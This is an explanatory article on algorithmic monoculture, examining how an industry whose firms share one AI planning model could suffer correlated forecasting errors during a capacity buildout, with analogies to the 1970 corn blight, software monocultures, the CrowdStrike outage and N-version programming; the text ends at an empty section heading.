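# Algorithmic monoculture and correlated errors when one planning model directs a whole industry

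## What it means for an industry to share one planning model

A planning model, or planner, is software or an AI system that forecasts demand, costs and delays and then recommends or decides what a firm should build, order and ship. Manufacturers have used computers for parts of this work since the 1960s. In the 2020s vendors began to add AI systems that can act on their own forecasts, and some now sell to many firms that supply one another. When each firm plans by its own method, some tend to overestimate while others underestimate. Firms that use the same planner may all overestimate together. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for reliance on a common algorithm. Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases and in the same direction.

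The problem matters most during a buildout, a rapid, large expansion of an industry's productive capacity across all the stages it depends on. Firms order machines and pour foundations long before they can sell what the new plants will make. By the time sales show that a forecast was wrong, they have already spent much of the money.

### From a forecast to an order

A hypothetical firm makes electric motors. Its planner forecasts that customers will want 9,600 motors next September. About 4 percent of finished motors fail their test, so the planner assumes a 96 percent yield and schedules 10,000 starts. Each motor takes 1.5 kilograms of copper wire, so the firm needs 15,000 kilograms. It has 3,000 in its warehouse and must order the other 12,000. The wire takes eight weeks to arrive, so the order has to go out in early July.

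Winding is the harder part. Each winding machine handles 2,000 motors a month, and the firm owns four, so it is one machine short. It could buy a fifth for $400,000, or pay an outside workshop $30 more per motor than winding in-house costs, which comes to $60,000 a month for 2,000 motors. If demand holds, the machine pays for itself in under seven months, and the planner recommends buying it. The machine takes ten months to arrive, so the firm has to order it the November before.

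Suppose that customers want only 7,680 motors. The firm then needs 8,000 starts, which the four old machines could have wound, so the fifth stands idle. If the firm notices by July, it can cut its copper order from 12,000 kilograms to 9,000. It cannot easily reverse its order for the fifth machine, which it placed ten months before September.

Lead time is the delay between deciding to order or build something and having it, and it largely determines how much damage a wrong forecast can do. Lead times for specialized parts can be long. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* that one aim of a new US Navy software contract was to cut the delivery time of a particular valve from 12 months to 10.

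AI planners do the same arithmetic with more data, and they redo it as the data change. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that combine past orders, market signals and economic data into a demand forecast. They then keep adjusting the master production schedule, which lists what a factory will finish and when, and the material requirements plan, which works backward from that schedule to parts and dates. Some agents only advise, such as OptiGuide, which joins a language model to an optimization solver, a program that searches for the best plan within stated limits. A manager can ask it in plain words what would happen if a supplier failed. Its designers validated it on a real case from Microsoft's cloud supply chain, according to *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026). Other agents act on their own, and the research firm Gartner (2025) gives the example of a procurement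 agent that buys supplies based on stock levels, projected demand and market conditions.

### A buildout with a hundred firms

The running example is a simple industry with a hundred firms, twenty at each of five stages of production: materials, components, machinery, power and final plants. The final plants could assemble batteries, chips or robots, and the argument would be the same. Refineries need machinery, power stations need components, and every firm needs power, so a shortage or glut at one stage can come back to affect the firms that caused it.

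Each firm decides how much capacity to add. A copper refiner considers another furnace, a motor maker another winding machine, a power company another generating station. All of these decisions depend partly on a guess about how many finished products customers will want once the new capacity is ready. If the hundred firms make that guess by a hundred different methods, some will guess high and others low. Their guesses would still not be fully independent, since the firms read the same news and buy the same market reports. A shared planner makes the guesses even more alike.

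### Three degrees of sharing

Firms can share a planner in a weak sense by buying the same vendor's software. Each firm still enters its own sales history, costs and targets, and makes its own plan. But they share the vendor's forecasting routines, default settings, and the standard figures it supplies where a customer has no records. If the vendor's standard lead time for a transformer is too short, every customer that relied on it will order transformers too late, while customers with good records of their own will avoid that error.

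A shared model is harder to notice when it runs inside different products. A firm may choose a vendor because its competitor uses another, yet get its forecasts from the same AI model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) point out in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* that when thousands of freight shippers choose carriers through a handful of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models that developers build products on), the market takes on whatever preferences those models share. Even models from different companies may share preferences. In the paper's simulation, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same carrier as their most frequent first choice on the first day. Counting vendors, or even models, can therefore overstate how many separate judgments an industry relies on.

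In the strongest case, one AI system holds the data of all hundred firms and issues a single plan that directs them. By contrast, if twenty copies of the same software advise twenty motor makers, each may recommend expanding to meet the same growth in demand, because no copy has the rivals' plans. A single planner can add up the twenty expansions and scale them back, so it would remove some coordination mistakes that shared software leaves in place. But if its estimate of total demand were wrong, the error would affect every firm, and no firm would have its own plan to compare it with.

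### How far firms have moved by late 2026

Large firms have spent a good deal on automated planning but handed over few decisions to it. Gibson (2026), in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, reports a Gartner survey from November and December 2025 of 243 senior leaders at organizations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It found that 83 percent of the organizations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning. Yet Gartner expects that by 2030 only 5 percent of organizations that automate some of their planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. Its analysts see the most room for automation in routine decisions such as restocking and the order in which to fill customers' orders. They expect people to keep deciding inventory policy and the design of the supply network, and the large commitments of a buildout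 look more like these decisions than the routine ones.

Other forecasts from the same firm sound much bolder. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that 60 percent of enterprises that use supply chain software will have adopted agentic features (AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) by 2030, up from 5 percent in 2025. It expects yearly spending on such software to grow from under $2 billion to $53 billion over the same period. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 70 percent of large organizations would use AI-based demand forecasting by 2030. These predictions are consistent with the slow growth of autonomy, because a firm can adopt an agent that drafts purchase orders and keep a manager who approves them. They deserve less weight than the survey because they are predictions from a company that sells advice about this software.

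The spread of AI forecasting may matter more for correlated errors than the spread of AI autonomy. If managers at a hundred firms approve plans based on the same wrong forecast, the firms overbuild together, even though a person signed each order. How much the managers' review helps depends on how often they have reason to doubt the forecast and something to check it against. Adoption figures don't measure this risk, because they count the firms that use AI but not how many use the same AI.

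Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that firms are not converging on one planning model. Gartner (2026) reported in May that firms assemble their systems for coordinating supply chains from several planning, visibility and analytics tools, and that no single platform yet supplies the whole. In its survey of 140 senior supply chain leaders, 17 percent of organizations were redesigning their processes around AI right away, while 83 percent were adding it step by step. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, observe that most uses of language models in supply chains have so far been limited to single narrow tasks, such as forecasting demand or deciding when to restock. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that most supply chains still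 depend on fragmented systems and on people who pass decisions between them. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software, so he has a commercial interest in finding this gap, but Gartner's survey is consistent with the claim.

The exceptions involve buildouts. In December 2025 the US Navy announced a $448 million investment in Ship OS, which uses software from the data company Palantir to combine data from shipbuilders, shipyards and suppliers and find bottlenecks. It aims first to speed up the building of nuclear submarines. According to the US Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), a pilot at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes, and a pilot at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard cut reviews of materials from weeks to under an hour. These are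 the customer's own figures, and they don't measure whether the faster schedules were also more accurate. Breaking Defense reports that the initial contract lasts two years and that Palantir hopes to reach 100 suppliers. Much of Palantir's pay depends on measured results, and the Navy wants the companies to find the tools useful enough to keep paying for them afterward. If they do, one vendor's software will be used at several stages of a single industry.

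Palantir has also sold planning software to firms at several stages of the data center buildout. Its product Chain Reaction, announced in December 2025, covers power generation, power distribution, construction and the running of data centers. Palantir named as founding partners the chipmaker Nvidia and CenterPoint Energy, a utility with about 7 million customers in four US states. Chain Reaction uses Nvidia's Nemotron AI models. *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies launched a supply chain management package in September 2026 that also uses Nemotron, and that Nvidia became its first customer, for server racks with 1.3 million parts. A few months earlier, the US builder McCarthy had signed a multi-year deal for a Palantir system that covers projects from early design to completion, according to Global Construction Review's *Palantir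 to help McCarthy use AI throughout the construction process* (2026).

In the running example, one vendor has customers in power, equipment and construction, and some of its products share a family of AI models. This is the weak form of sharing, with a little of the middle form. The customers signed separate contracts, and a utility and a builder that both use Palantir may enter very different data and get unrelated plans. No industry yet has one planner that directs all its firms, and on present evidence none is close.

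### The argument in five premises

The case that a shared planner would make an industry fragile depends on five claims:

1. Firms converge on one planner, or on planners that share the parts that determine their answers.
2. The planner's errors then coincide, so that many firms make the same mistake at the same time.
3. The errors reach every stage of the industry, which leaves no stage free to make up for the others.
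4. Firms find the errors late, after they have committed money to orders and construction.
5. The resulting loss exceeds what the firms gain from planning with a shared model.

Each premise can fail separately. Firms might keep using different tools. They might share software but feed it such different data that their errors diverge. An error might stay at one stage. For example, a wrong yield for copper refining hurts refiners and their customers far more than it hurts power companies. A mistaken demand forecast for a product with weekly sales might be noticed within a month, whereas a mistaken estimate of how long a new plant lasts could take decades to show. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole argument only about 33 percent. That figure is a little too low, because most of the premises can be partly true.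 If half the industry converges, or the errors reach three stages out of five, there is still a smaller loss.

The last premise is probably the hardest to judge, because the gains from shared planning could be large. In a simulated supply chain, AI agents in the best setup that Long and colleagues tried cut costs by up to 80 percent compared with teams of students. A shared planner that makes fewer mistakes than any firm's own staff could be the better choice even if its mistakes affect every firm at once. The alternative is a hundred firms that plan separately, many with worse forecasts, so the choice depends on how much harm it does when a whole industry is wrong at the same time.

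## What algorithmic monoculture is and what it is not

"Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop, or a single variety of it, over a large area. Computer scientists began using the term in the 1990s for networks in which most machines run the same software, and researchers who study hiring and lending later applied it to algorithms. In both farming and computing, people shared a weakness for years without knowing it or being harmed by it.

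### Corn and computers

Seed companies produce hybrid corn seed by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the seed-bearing plants from fertilizing themselves. Workers once did this by pulling off the tassels, which shed the pollen. From the early 1960s companies saved that labor by using plants whose cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, kept them from making pollen. The most popular of these cytoplasms came from Texas, and Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 contained it. Breeders had not known that it also made plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, which had been a minor disease until then.

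In 1970 the wind carried spores of southern corn leaf blight from the Southeast as far as Minnesota. The corn harvest came in about 700 million bushels, or 15 percent, below the original forecast of 4.8 billion, though drought caused part of the shortfall. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, an article in *Phytopathology*, puts the loss from the blight at about 16 percent of the crop, worth about $8 billion in today's money.

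Almost all the corn was vulnerable, yet about 85 percent of the expected harvest survived. Bauer explains that the epidemic needed a susceptible crop, the new strain and warm, damp weather together. In 1971 the fungus was still present and many farmers still planted corn with Texas cytoplasm, but cool, dry weather in midsummer held the disease back and yields set a record. The share of an industry that uses one planner is similar to the share of corn with Texas cytoplasm. It measures how much of the industry an error could affect, but the loss also depends on the size of the error and what else happens that year.

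According to Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the term "monoculture" to computers, in 1997. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the comparison famous. Windows then made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States, so a worm that worked on one machine would work on nearly all of them. A trade association that had already warned about Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, but the central point doesn't depend on the source. Spare equipment, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults, but spare computers with the same flaw give little protection against an attack that can reach them all. Only a different kind of computer will help. For the same reason, twenty copies of one planning model don't provide twenty independent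 checks on a forecast.

Bruce Schneier, who contributed to the report, later qualified it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He observed that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. Diversity also costs money, since a company that runs two systems needs experts in both. Schneier thought that two systems were little better than one, because two is far fewer than the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers traditionally grew.

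Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and argued that the usual warning "oversimplifies and misleads." Their reasoning appears in Schneider's (2008) report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, on a workshop they ran about a US Air Force plan to put the same software on all its desktop computers. Many break-ins exploit mistakes in how someone set up a particular machine, and most of those mistakes disappear if everyone uses one setup that experts have prepared carefully. Flaws in the software itself then become more dangerous because every machine has them, so Birman and Schneider recommended combining the common setup with automatic random variation in how each copy runs.

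A shared planner involves a similar trade-off. A small motor maker that enters the wrong yield or forgets to allow for a supplier's holidays may do much better with a vendor's tested defaults, even though it then shares any error in them with the vendor's other customers.

Planning also differs from farming and computer security in how failures arise and spread, so the analogy is imperfect. Spores spread from field to field, and worm writers look for the flaw that most machines share. A planning error needs no attacker and doesn't have to spread between firms, because the planner gives it to each firm directly. Firms therefore can't protect themselves by keeping their distance from other users, as a farmer might by planting far from an infected field. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging algorithmic monoculture by a quick comparison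 with agriculture and conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

### From one algorithm to shared parts

Most later work starts from the definition in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which uses "algorithmic monoculture" for a state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm." In the paper's example, two firms that rank job applicants can each use their own judgment or buy a ranking from the same vendor. The paper proves that the shared ranking can leave both firms worse off under normal conditions, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment.

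The definition covers only how firms decide, not whether they decide well. An industry can therefore be a monoculture for years without anyone noticing a correlated error, as the corn crop was in the 1960s. Conversely, firms that share no software may make the same mistake because they all believed the same rumor.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to include similar systems as well as identical ones. Few firms use exactly the same system, but many use systems that share training data (the examples a model learns from) or a foundation model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that decision-makers that share these components will tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. If two systems each get 10 percent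 of cases wrong, independent errors would make both wrong on 1 percent of cases. If both are actually wrong on 4 percent, the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 means that the systems fail together more often than they would by chance.

Sharing training data reliably raised this measure on three datasets used in fairness research. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. Outcomes were more alike when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they adjusted the model itself. If this holds for planners, two vendors that build on the same AI model and barely change it would be more likely to share its errors than two that retrain it heavily. But the experiments classified images, text and records of people, using models far smaller than those of 2026, so they are weak evidence about software that plans factories.

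American corn hybrids also shared a component. Shike's *When the Corn Died* quotes a warning that the plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote in the spring of 1970. The hybrids came from many inbred lines and so varied genetically, but their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform." A farmer who planted hybrids from three companies could therefore have had the same weakness in every field. Hooker had noticed the symptoms the previous fall, when the companies had already harvested the seed for 1970.

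The American chestnut is a more extreme case. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) describes it as a genetically varied species that a fungus nearly destroyed because the trees shared one susceptible trait. The Council also points out that a crop is vulnerable when its plants share the trait a disease attacks, and that uniformity alone doesn't make it vulnerable.

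The same distinction applies to planners. Firms need common part numbers and file formats to trade with one another, and these don't make their forecasts alike, but using a shared demand forecast does. For planning, algorithmic monoculture is best defined as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share the parts that determine their answers. In a polyculture, they use different and at least partly independent methods.

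### Five reasons why firms act alike

Suppose all twenty motor makers in the running example order another winding machine in the same November. They may all be right. If customers are about to buy more motors, twenty good forecasts will agree, and nobody would want them to differ. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring managers at different companies often agreed before they had algorithms, partly because the companies needed the same kind of worker. But if the orders turn out to be a mistake, the firms could have come to make it together in at least five ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

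The companies in an industry may all use the same planning model. In that case, some would have to switch to a planner with a different base model, or the vendor would have to adapt the shared model separately for each customer.

Firms may use different models but feed them the same data, such as one market report or one vendor's table of standard lead times. Switching models would not help, because the new model would use the same data. The firms would need another source or their own records, and small firms often have too few records to check a market report against.

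Copying differs from algorithmic monoculture because it takes time. One motor maker orders a machine, and its rivals hear of it from the supplier and order too, assuming the first firm knows something. If nineteen rivals do this, their orders contain very little information about demand. Firms could avoid this by writing down their own forecasts before they look at what others have ordered. Keeping orders secret for longer would also weaken copying, but it would make it harder for firms to notice that they are all expanding at once.

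Firms can also have different models, different data and no knowledge of one another, and still follow the same rule when something goes wrong. Each might double its order whenever a supplier's lead time passes twelve months. In an ordinary month their orders would look unrelated. Then a fire at one supplier pushes everyone's lead times past twelve months, and all twenty double their orders in the same week. To prevent this, the firms would have to choose different thresholds or spread their responses over several weeks. Better forecasts would do little. Economists use "herding" both for copying and for reacting the same way to the same signal.

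Finally, the firms may have agreed to act together. A cartel usually wants less capacity than competing firms would build, because scarcity keeps prices high, so collusion is a poor explanation for twenty unnecessary machines, though it could better explain a failure to order twenty that were needed. Giving each firm different software wouldn't stop collusion, since the firms want the same result and would override any advice that conflicted with it. Breaking up such an agreement takes competition law. A shared planner can make that law harder to apply, because a vendor that sees every firm's plans could help them coordinate, and because firms whose planners all advise restraint may appear to have colluded even if they never communicated.

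These causes often occur together. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed." Lenders could have converged by buying the same scores, using the same records or imitating each other, and a regulator would need to know which to prevent another such failure.

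The surest way to find the cause of correlated errors is to change one factor at a time. UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a trial in Wisconsin, before the 1970 epidemic, in which plant pathologists planted inbred corn lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The plants with the Texas type were susceptible and the others were resistant, so the cytoplasm had to be the cause. A vendor could run a similar trial by giving its planner a different market forecast, or by giving the same forecast to a different planner, and seeing which change alters the recommended orders. The trial wouldn't detect copying or collusion, which take place outside the software.

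### Wrong answers and stopped services

Firms that depend on one planner are also exposed to its outages. An outage, like a wrong forecast, affects many firms at once, but it is obvious, while a wrong forecast may look just like a right one. The July 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software is a useful test of this distinction.

CrowdStrike's software monitors the computers of many large organizations for attacks. On July 19 the company sent out a small update that crashed the Windows machines that received it. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The harm was still widespread because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted health care organizations and government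 agencies. A planning model that directs a small share of an industry's firms could likewise matter a great deal if those firms supplied the industry's power.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The software's definitions listed 21 inputs for a new type of detection rule, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because the rules accepted any value for the 21st input and the program never read it. When a rule in the July update required a particular value, the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty update.

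For the airlines, this was clearly a stopped service. They knew within minutes that something had failed, and they did not act on a wrong answer from their computers. It was still a monoculture because many organizations relied on the same software. Spare Windows machines with the same software and update would have failed too. Inside CrowdStrike, the failure was more like a correlated error. The definitions and the program that checked updates against them contained the same wrong number, so the check could not catch the mistake.

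The repair shows why the two kinds of failure need different safeguards. By July 29 about 99 percent of the affected type of software was running again. CrowdStrike also began to release such updates in stages, so that a small group of machines gets each one first, and gave customers more control over when they install them. Staged release works well against crashes because the first group notices at once, but it would do much less against a planner that overestimates demand two years ahead. The first customers would get plans that looked normal, and the vendor would see no reason to hold the update back from everyone else. A firm can usually work from last week's schedule for a few days if its planner stops, but it has no reason to look for another schedule if the planner is wrong and the plans look normal.

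### Two cases that test the definition

Rival motor makers might use entirely different planners but all start from one public forecast of the motor market. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition this is not a monoculture, because the firms use different algorithms. Under the broader definition it depends on how much the public forecast determines the planners' answers. Suppose the public forecast is that demand will grow by 30 percent, when it will actually grow by 5. A planner that gives the public forecast 90 percent of the weight and the firm's own accurate figures the other 10 percent will predict growth of 27.5 percent, which is 22.5 percentage points too high. A planner that reverses the weights will predict 7.5 percent, only 2.5 points too high. If most firms' planners give the public forecast 90 percent of the weight, the firms are a monoculture in forecasting demand, whatever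 software they bought. They may still be a polyculture in other respects, such as how they estimate yields.

The opposite case is one planner that advises each firm from its own private data. All the firms use the same algorithm, so this is a monoculture even under the narrow definition. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model doesn't cover it, because they assume that every firm using the algorithm receives the same ranking. The planner might tell one motor maker to expect orders for 4,000 motors, another 9,600 and a third 20,000, and anyone who compared the three plans would take them for separate judgments.

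Now suppose that the planner treats a temporary surge in each firm's sales as lasting growth. Customers then order 3,200, 7,680 and 16,000 motors, so every forecast was exactly 25 percent too high, although the firms received different advice. If each error had instead come from a gap in one firm's records, the errors could have been unrelated even though the firms shared an algorithm. Comparing the firms' plans can't distinguish these cases. That requires comparing each forecast with later orders and checking whether the errors were in the same direction.

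## Correlated errors and how much independent judgment remains

When twenty motor makers each plan their own capacity, the industry's total error is the sum of their errors. How much those errors cancel out depends on how strongly they move together, which the correlation coefficient, r, measures for any two firms. The coefficient is 0 when the errors show no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 when they always move in step.

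### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose that N firms forecast the same quantity, and that each firm's errors average zero over many forecasts. Each firm's squared errors have the same average, s², called the variance, so s is roughly the size of a typical error. For any two firms, the average product of their errors is r × s², where r is the correlation between their errors.

The error of the average forecast is the sum of the N errors divided by N. To find its variance, square that sum. The square contains N terms in which a firm's error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average. It also contains N(N − 1) terms in which two different firms' errors multiply each other, each worth r × s². Dividing everything by N² gives:

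variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

As more firms join, (1 − r)s²/N shrinks toward zero, but r × s² stays the same because it does not depend on N. If r is 0.3, the average of 20 forecasts has a variance of 0.335s², and the average of 100 has a variance of 0.307s². Adding more firms cannot bring the variance below 0.3s².

Real forecasters' errors are not all equally correlated, but Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula still holds on average if s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by s². They applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants a quarter since 1990. The forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five to ten forecasters captured nearly all the benefit of averaging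 the whole group.

Disease forecasting has the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that averaging 28 equally skilled models would remove almost all of their error if the errors were independent, about half if they were moderately correlated, and less than a third if they were strongly correlated. When the researchers sorted 58 real models into 20 clusters by how similar their errors were, one cluster still held 14 models, with an average correlation of 0.86.

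### The effective number of independent judgments

The average of n fully independent forecasters has a variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance of the correlated average gives the number of independent forecasters who would do equally well:

effective number = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.70 have an effective number of 10/7.3, or about 1.4. A thousand would still have an effective number of about 1.4, because it can never exceed 1/r when r is positive. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes such upper bounds as "remarkably low." The roughly 40 economists in the survey are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth.

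Negative correlation would raise the effective number above N, since firms would tend to err in opposite directions. Two firms can do this easily, but a large group cannot, because two firms that both err in the opposite direction from a third err in the same direction as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the lower limit on the correlation, when all pairs of firms are equally correlated, as −1/(N − 1), or about −0.05 for twenty firms.

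The effective number also assumes that the forecasters are about equally good. An independent forecast is worth little if it is much less accurate than the others. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) examines 145 software projects with a recorded early human estimate of the work required. The errors in the human estimates correlated at only 0.31 to 0.34 with those of three statistical models, while the models' errors correlated with one another at about 0.92. But the human estimates were also far more accurate, and giving all four estimates equal weight increased the average error by 90 percent compared with using the human estimate alone. A rule that learned from past errors gave the human estimate about 90 percent of the weight and did almost as well as the human estimate alone.

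### Scatter and shared bias

The effective number measures how much forecasts scatter around their usual error, so it does not capture a bias they all share. Suppose that over four quarters one motor maker overestimates demand by 30, 10, 30 and 10 percent, and another by 30, 30, 10 and 10 percent. Each forecast is 20 percent too high on average, but the correlation between the two firms' errors is zero because a correlation coefficient subtracts each firm's average error first. The firms therefore count as two independent judgments, although both would build too much in every quarter.

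Adding firms would not remove a shared bias. If twenty firms each had an upward bias of 20 percent plus unrelated errors, their average forecast would vary little but would still be about 20 percent too high.

One remedy is to multiply the raw errors without subtracting the averages. On that measure the two motor makers score 0.8 instead of 0, and their effective number falls from 2 to 1.1. Ihsine and Ihsine use these raw products to choose weights for combining estimates. A stable bias is easier to fix than scatter, because a firm that knows it always guesses 20 percent too high can scale its forecast down. But the firm needs a record of similar forecasts and their outcomes to learn this, and it may not have one for an industry that has never expanded so fast.

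### How much better a shared model has to be

Suppose that each of the twenty motor makers typically misses demand by 1,000 motors a year, and that their errors correlate at 0.3. The industry's total would typically miss by about 4,500 motors if the errors were independent, and by 20,000 if they were identical. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives √0.335 × 20,000, or about 11,600 motors.

Now suppose all twenty firms adopt one model, and its errors are the same for every firm. The industry's total error is then 20 times the model's error. It falls below the previous 11,600 only if the model misses by less than about 580 motors per firm, about 42 percent less than the typical firm's error before. A model that cut that error by 30 percent, to 700 motors, would look like a success at every firm, but the industry's total error would rise to 14,000, or 21 percent more than before.

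The shared model can produce a larger total error for the industry even though it beats every single firm, because the errors of separate firms partly cancel when they are added together. With twenty firms, the average retains only a twentieth of the variance that is particular to each firm. A planner that averaged the twenty forecasts and gave every firm the result would be exactly at the break-even point, with each firm's own error falling by 42 percent and the industry's total error unchanged.

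The required improvement depends heavily on how alike the firms' errors were before they shared a model:

| Correlation between the firms' own errors | Effective number of 20 firms | Industry-wide error relative to one firm's | Cut in error a shared model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 10% |

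*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical within human forecasting crowds, while those among the professional economists ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. Motor makers who read the same market reports are probably more like the economists than the crowd. If so, a shared model may need to cut errors by only 10 to 20 percent, and the case against sharing is weaker than in the 0.3 example.

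A smaller required cut is not always easier to achieve, though. Much of the error that economists share may come from events nobody could have foreseen, which a shared model would also miss. If the model can't reduce the shared part of the error at all, it has to remove at least 95 percent of the firm-specific variance to break even, whatever the correlation was.

The example also assumes that the shared model's errors are identical at every firm, as they would be if all twenty used one demand forecast. If firms shared software but entered their own data, their errors might correlate at 0.8, and the model would need to cut the typical error by only about 36 percent. Finally, the example assumes that customers can buy from whichever firm has motors to spare. If each firm's motors fit only its own customers' machines, a surplus at one firm can't make up for a shortage at another, and any improvement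 in each firm's forecast is a gain.

### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Errors can correlate even when people work separately and share nothing, because some cases are hard for everyone. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the computer acts on the majority's output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Airbus used a two-program version to control the slats and flaps of the A310 airliner.

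Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and checked the results against a heavily tested reference program.

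The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Every shared fault that the researchers found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university do not seem to explain these faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Several others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others. When the researchers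 asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

The finding was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some supporters of N-version programming of misstating what they had done. Their original conclusion was fairly narrow. They had tested one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they wrote that the result might not extend to others. They also did not conclude that the method was useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on every test. The vote would have been even more reliable if the programs had failed independently, and an engineer who assumed they did would have overestimated the system's reliability.

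Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. For each input, they considered the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Randomly chosen programs fail independently only if that share is the same for practically every input. Their example uses two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40 percent chance of landing tails, and under another a 60 percent chance. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for independent coins, because the same condition affects both, even though neither coin affects the other.

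A small difference like this can matter a good deal when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they made up a plausible pattern in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Under their pattern, reaching that rate took 17 programs. They also showed that on any input where more than half of all programmers would fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

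The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Suppose demand follows its trend in nine years out of ten, and in those years each motor maker has a 5 percent chance of a serious forecasting error. In the tenth year demand turns, and the chance is 60 percent. Each firm then makes a serious error in 10.5 percent of all years. If two firms' errors were independent, both firms would be seriously wrong in about 1.1 percent of years. They are actually both wrong in 3.8 percent, a correlation of about 0.29. The firms share no software, data or gossip, yet their errors correlate about as strongly as in the break-even example. Nearly all of their joint failures happen in the years when demand turns, which are also the years when overbuilding costs the most.

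Testing may make the remaining errors more alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary tests might catch one programmer's peculiar mistakes more easily than mistakes that come from a shared misunderstanding. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines whether making each program more reliable also makes the programs less diverse. Planning vendors that all correct the errors they find in ordinary years could likewise end up with planners that fail mainly when demand changes direction. The question has become practical again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with doing so.

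### How to measure correlated errors

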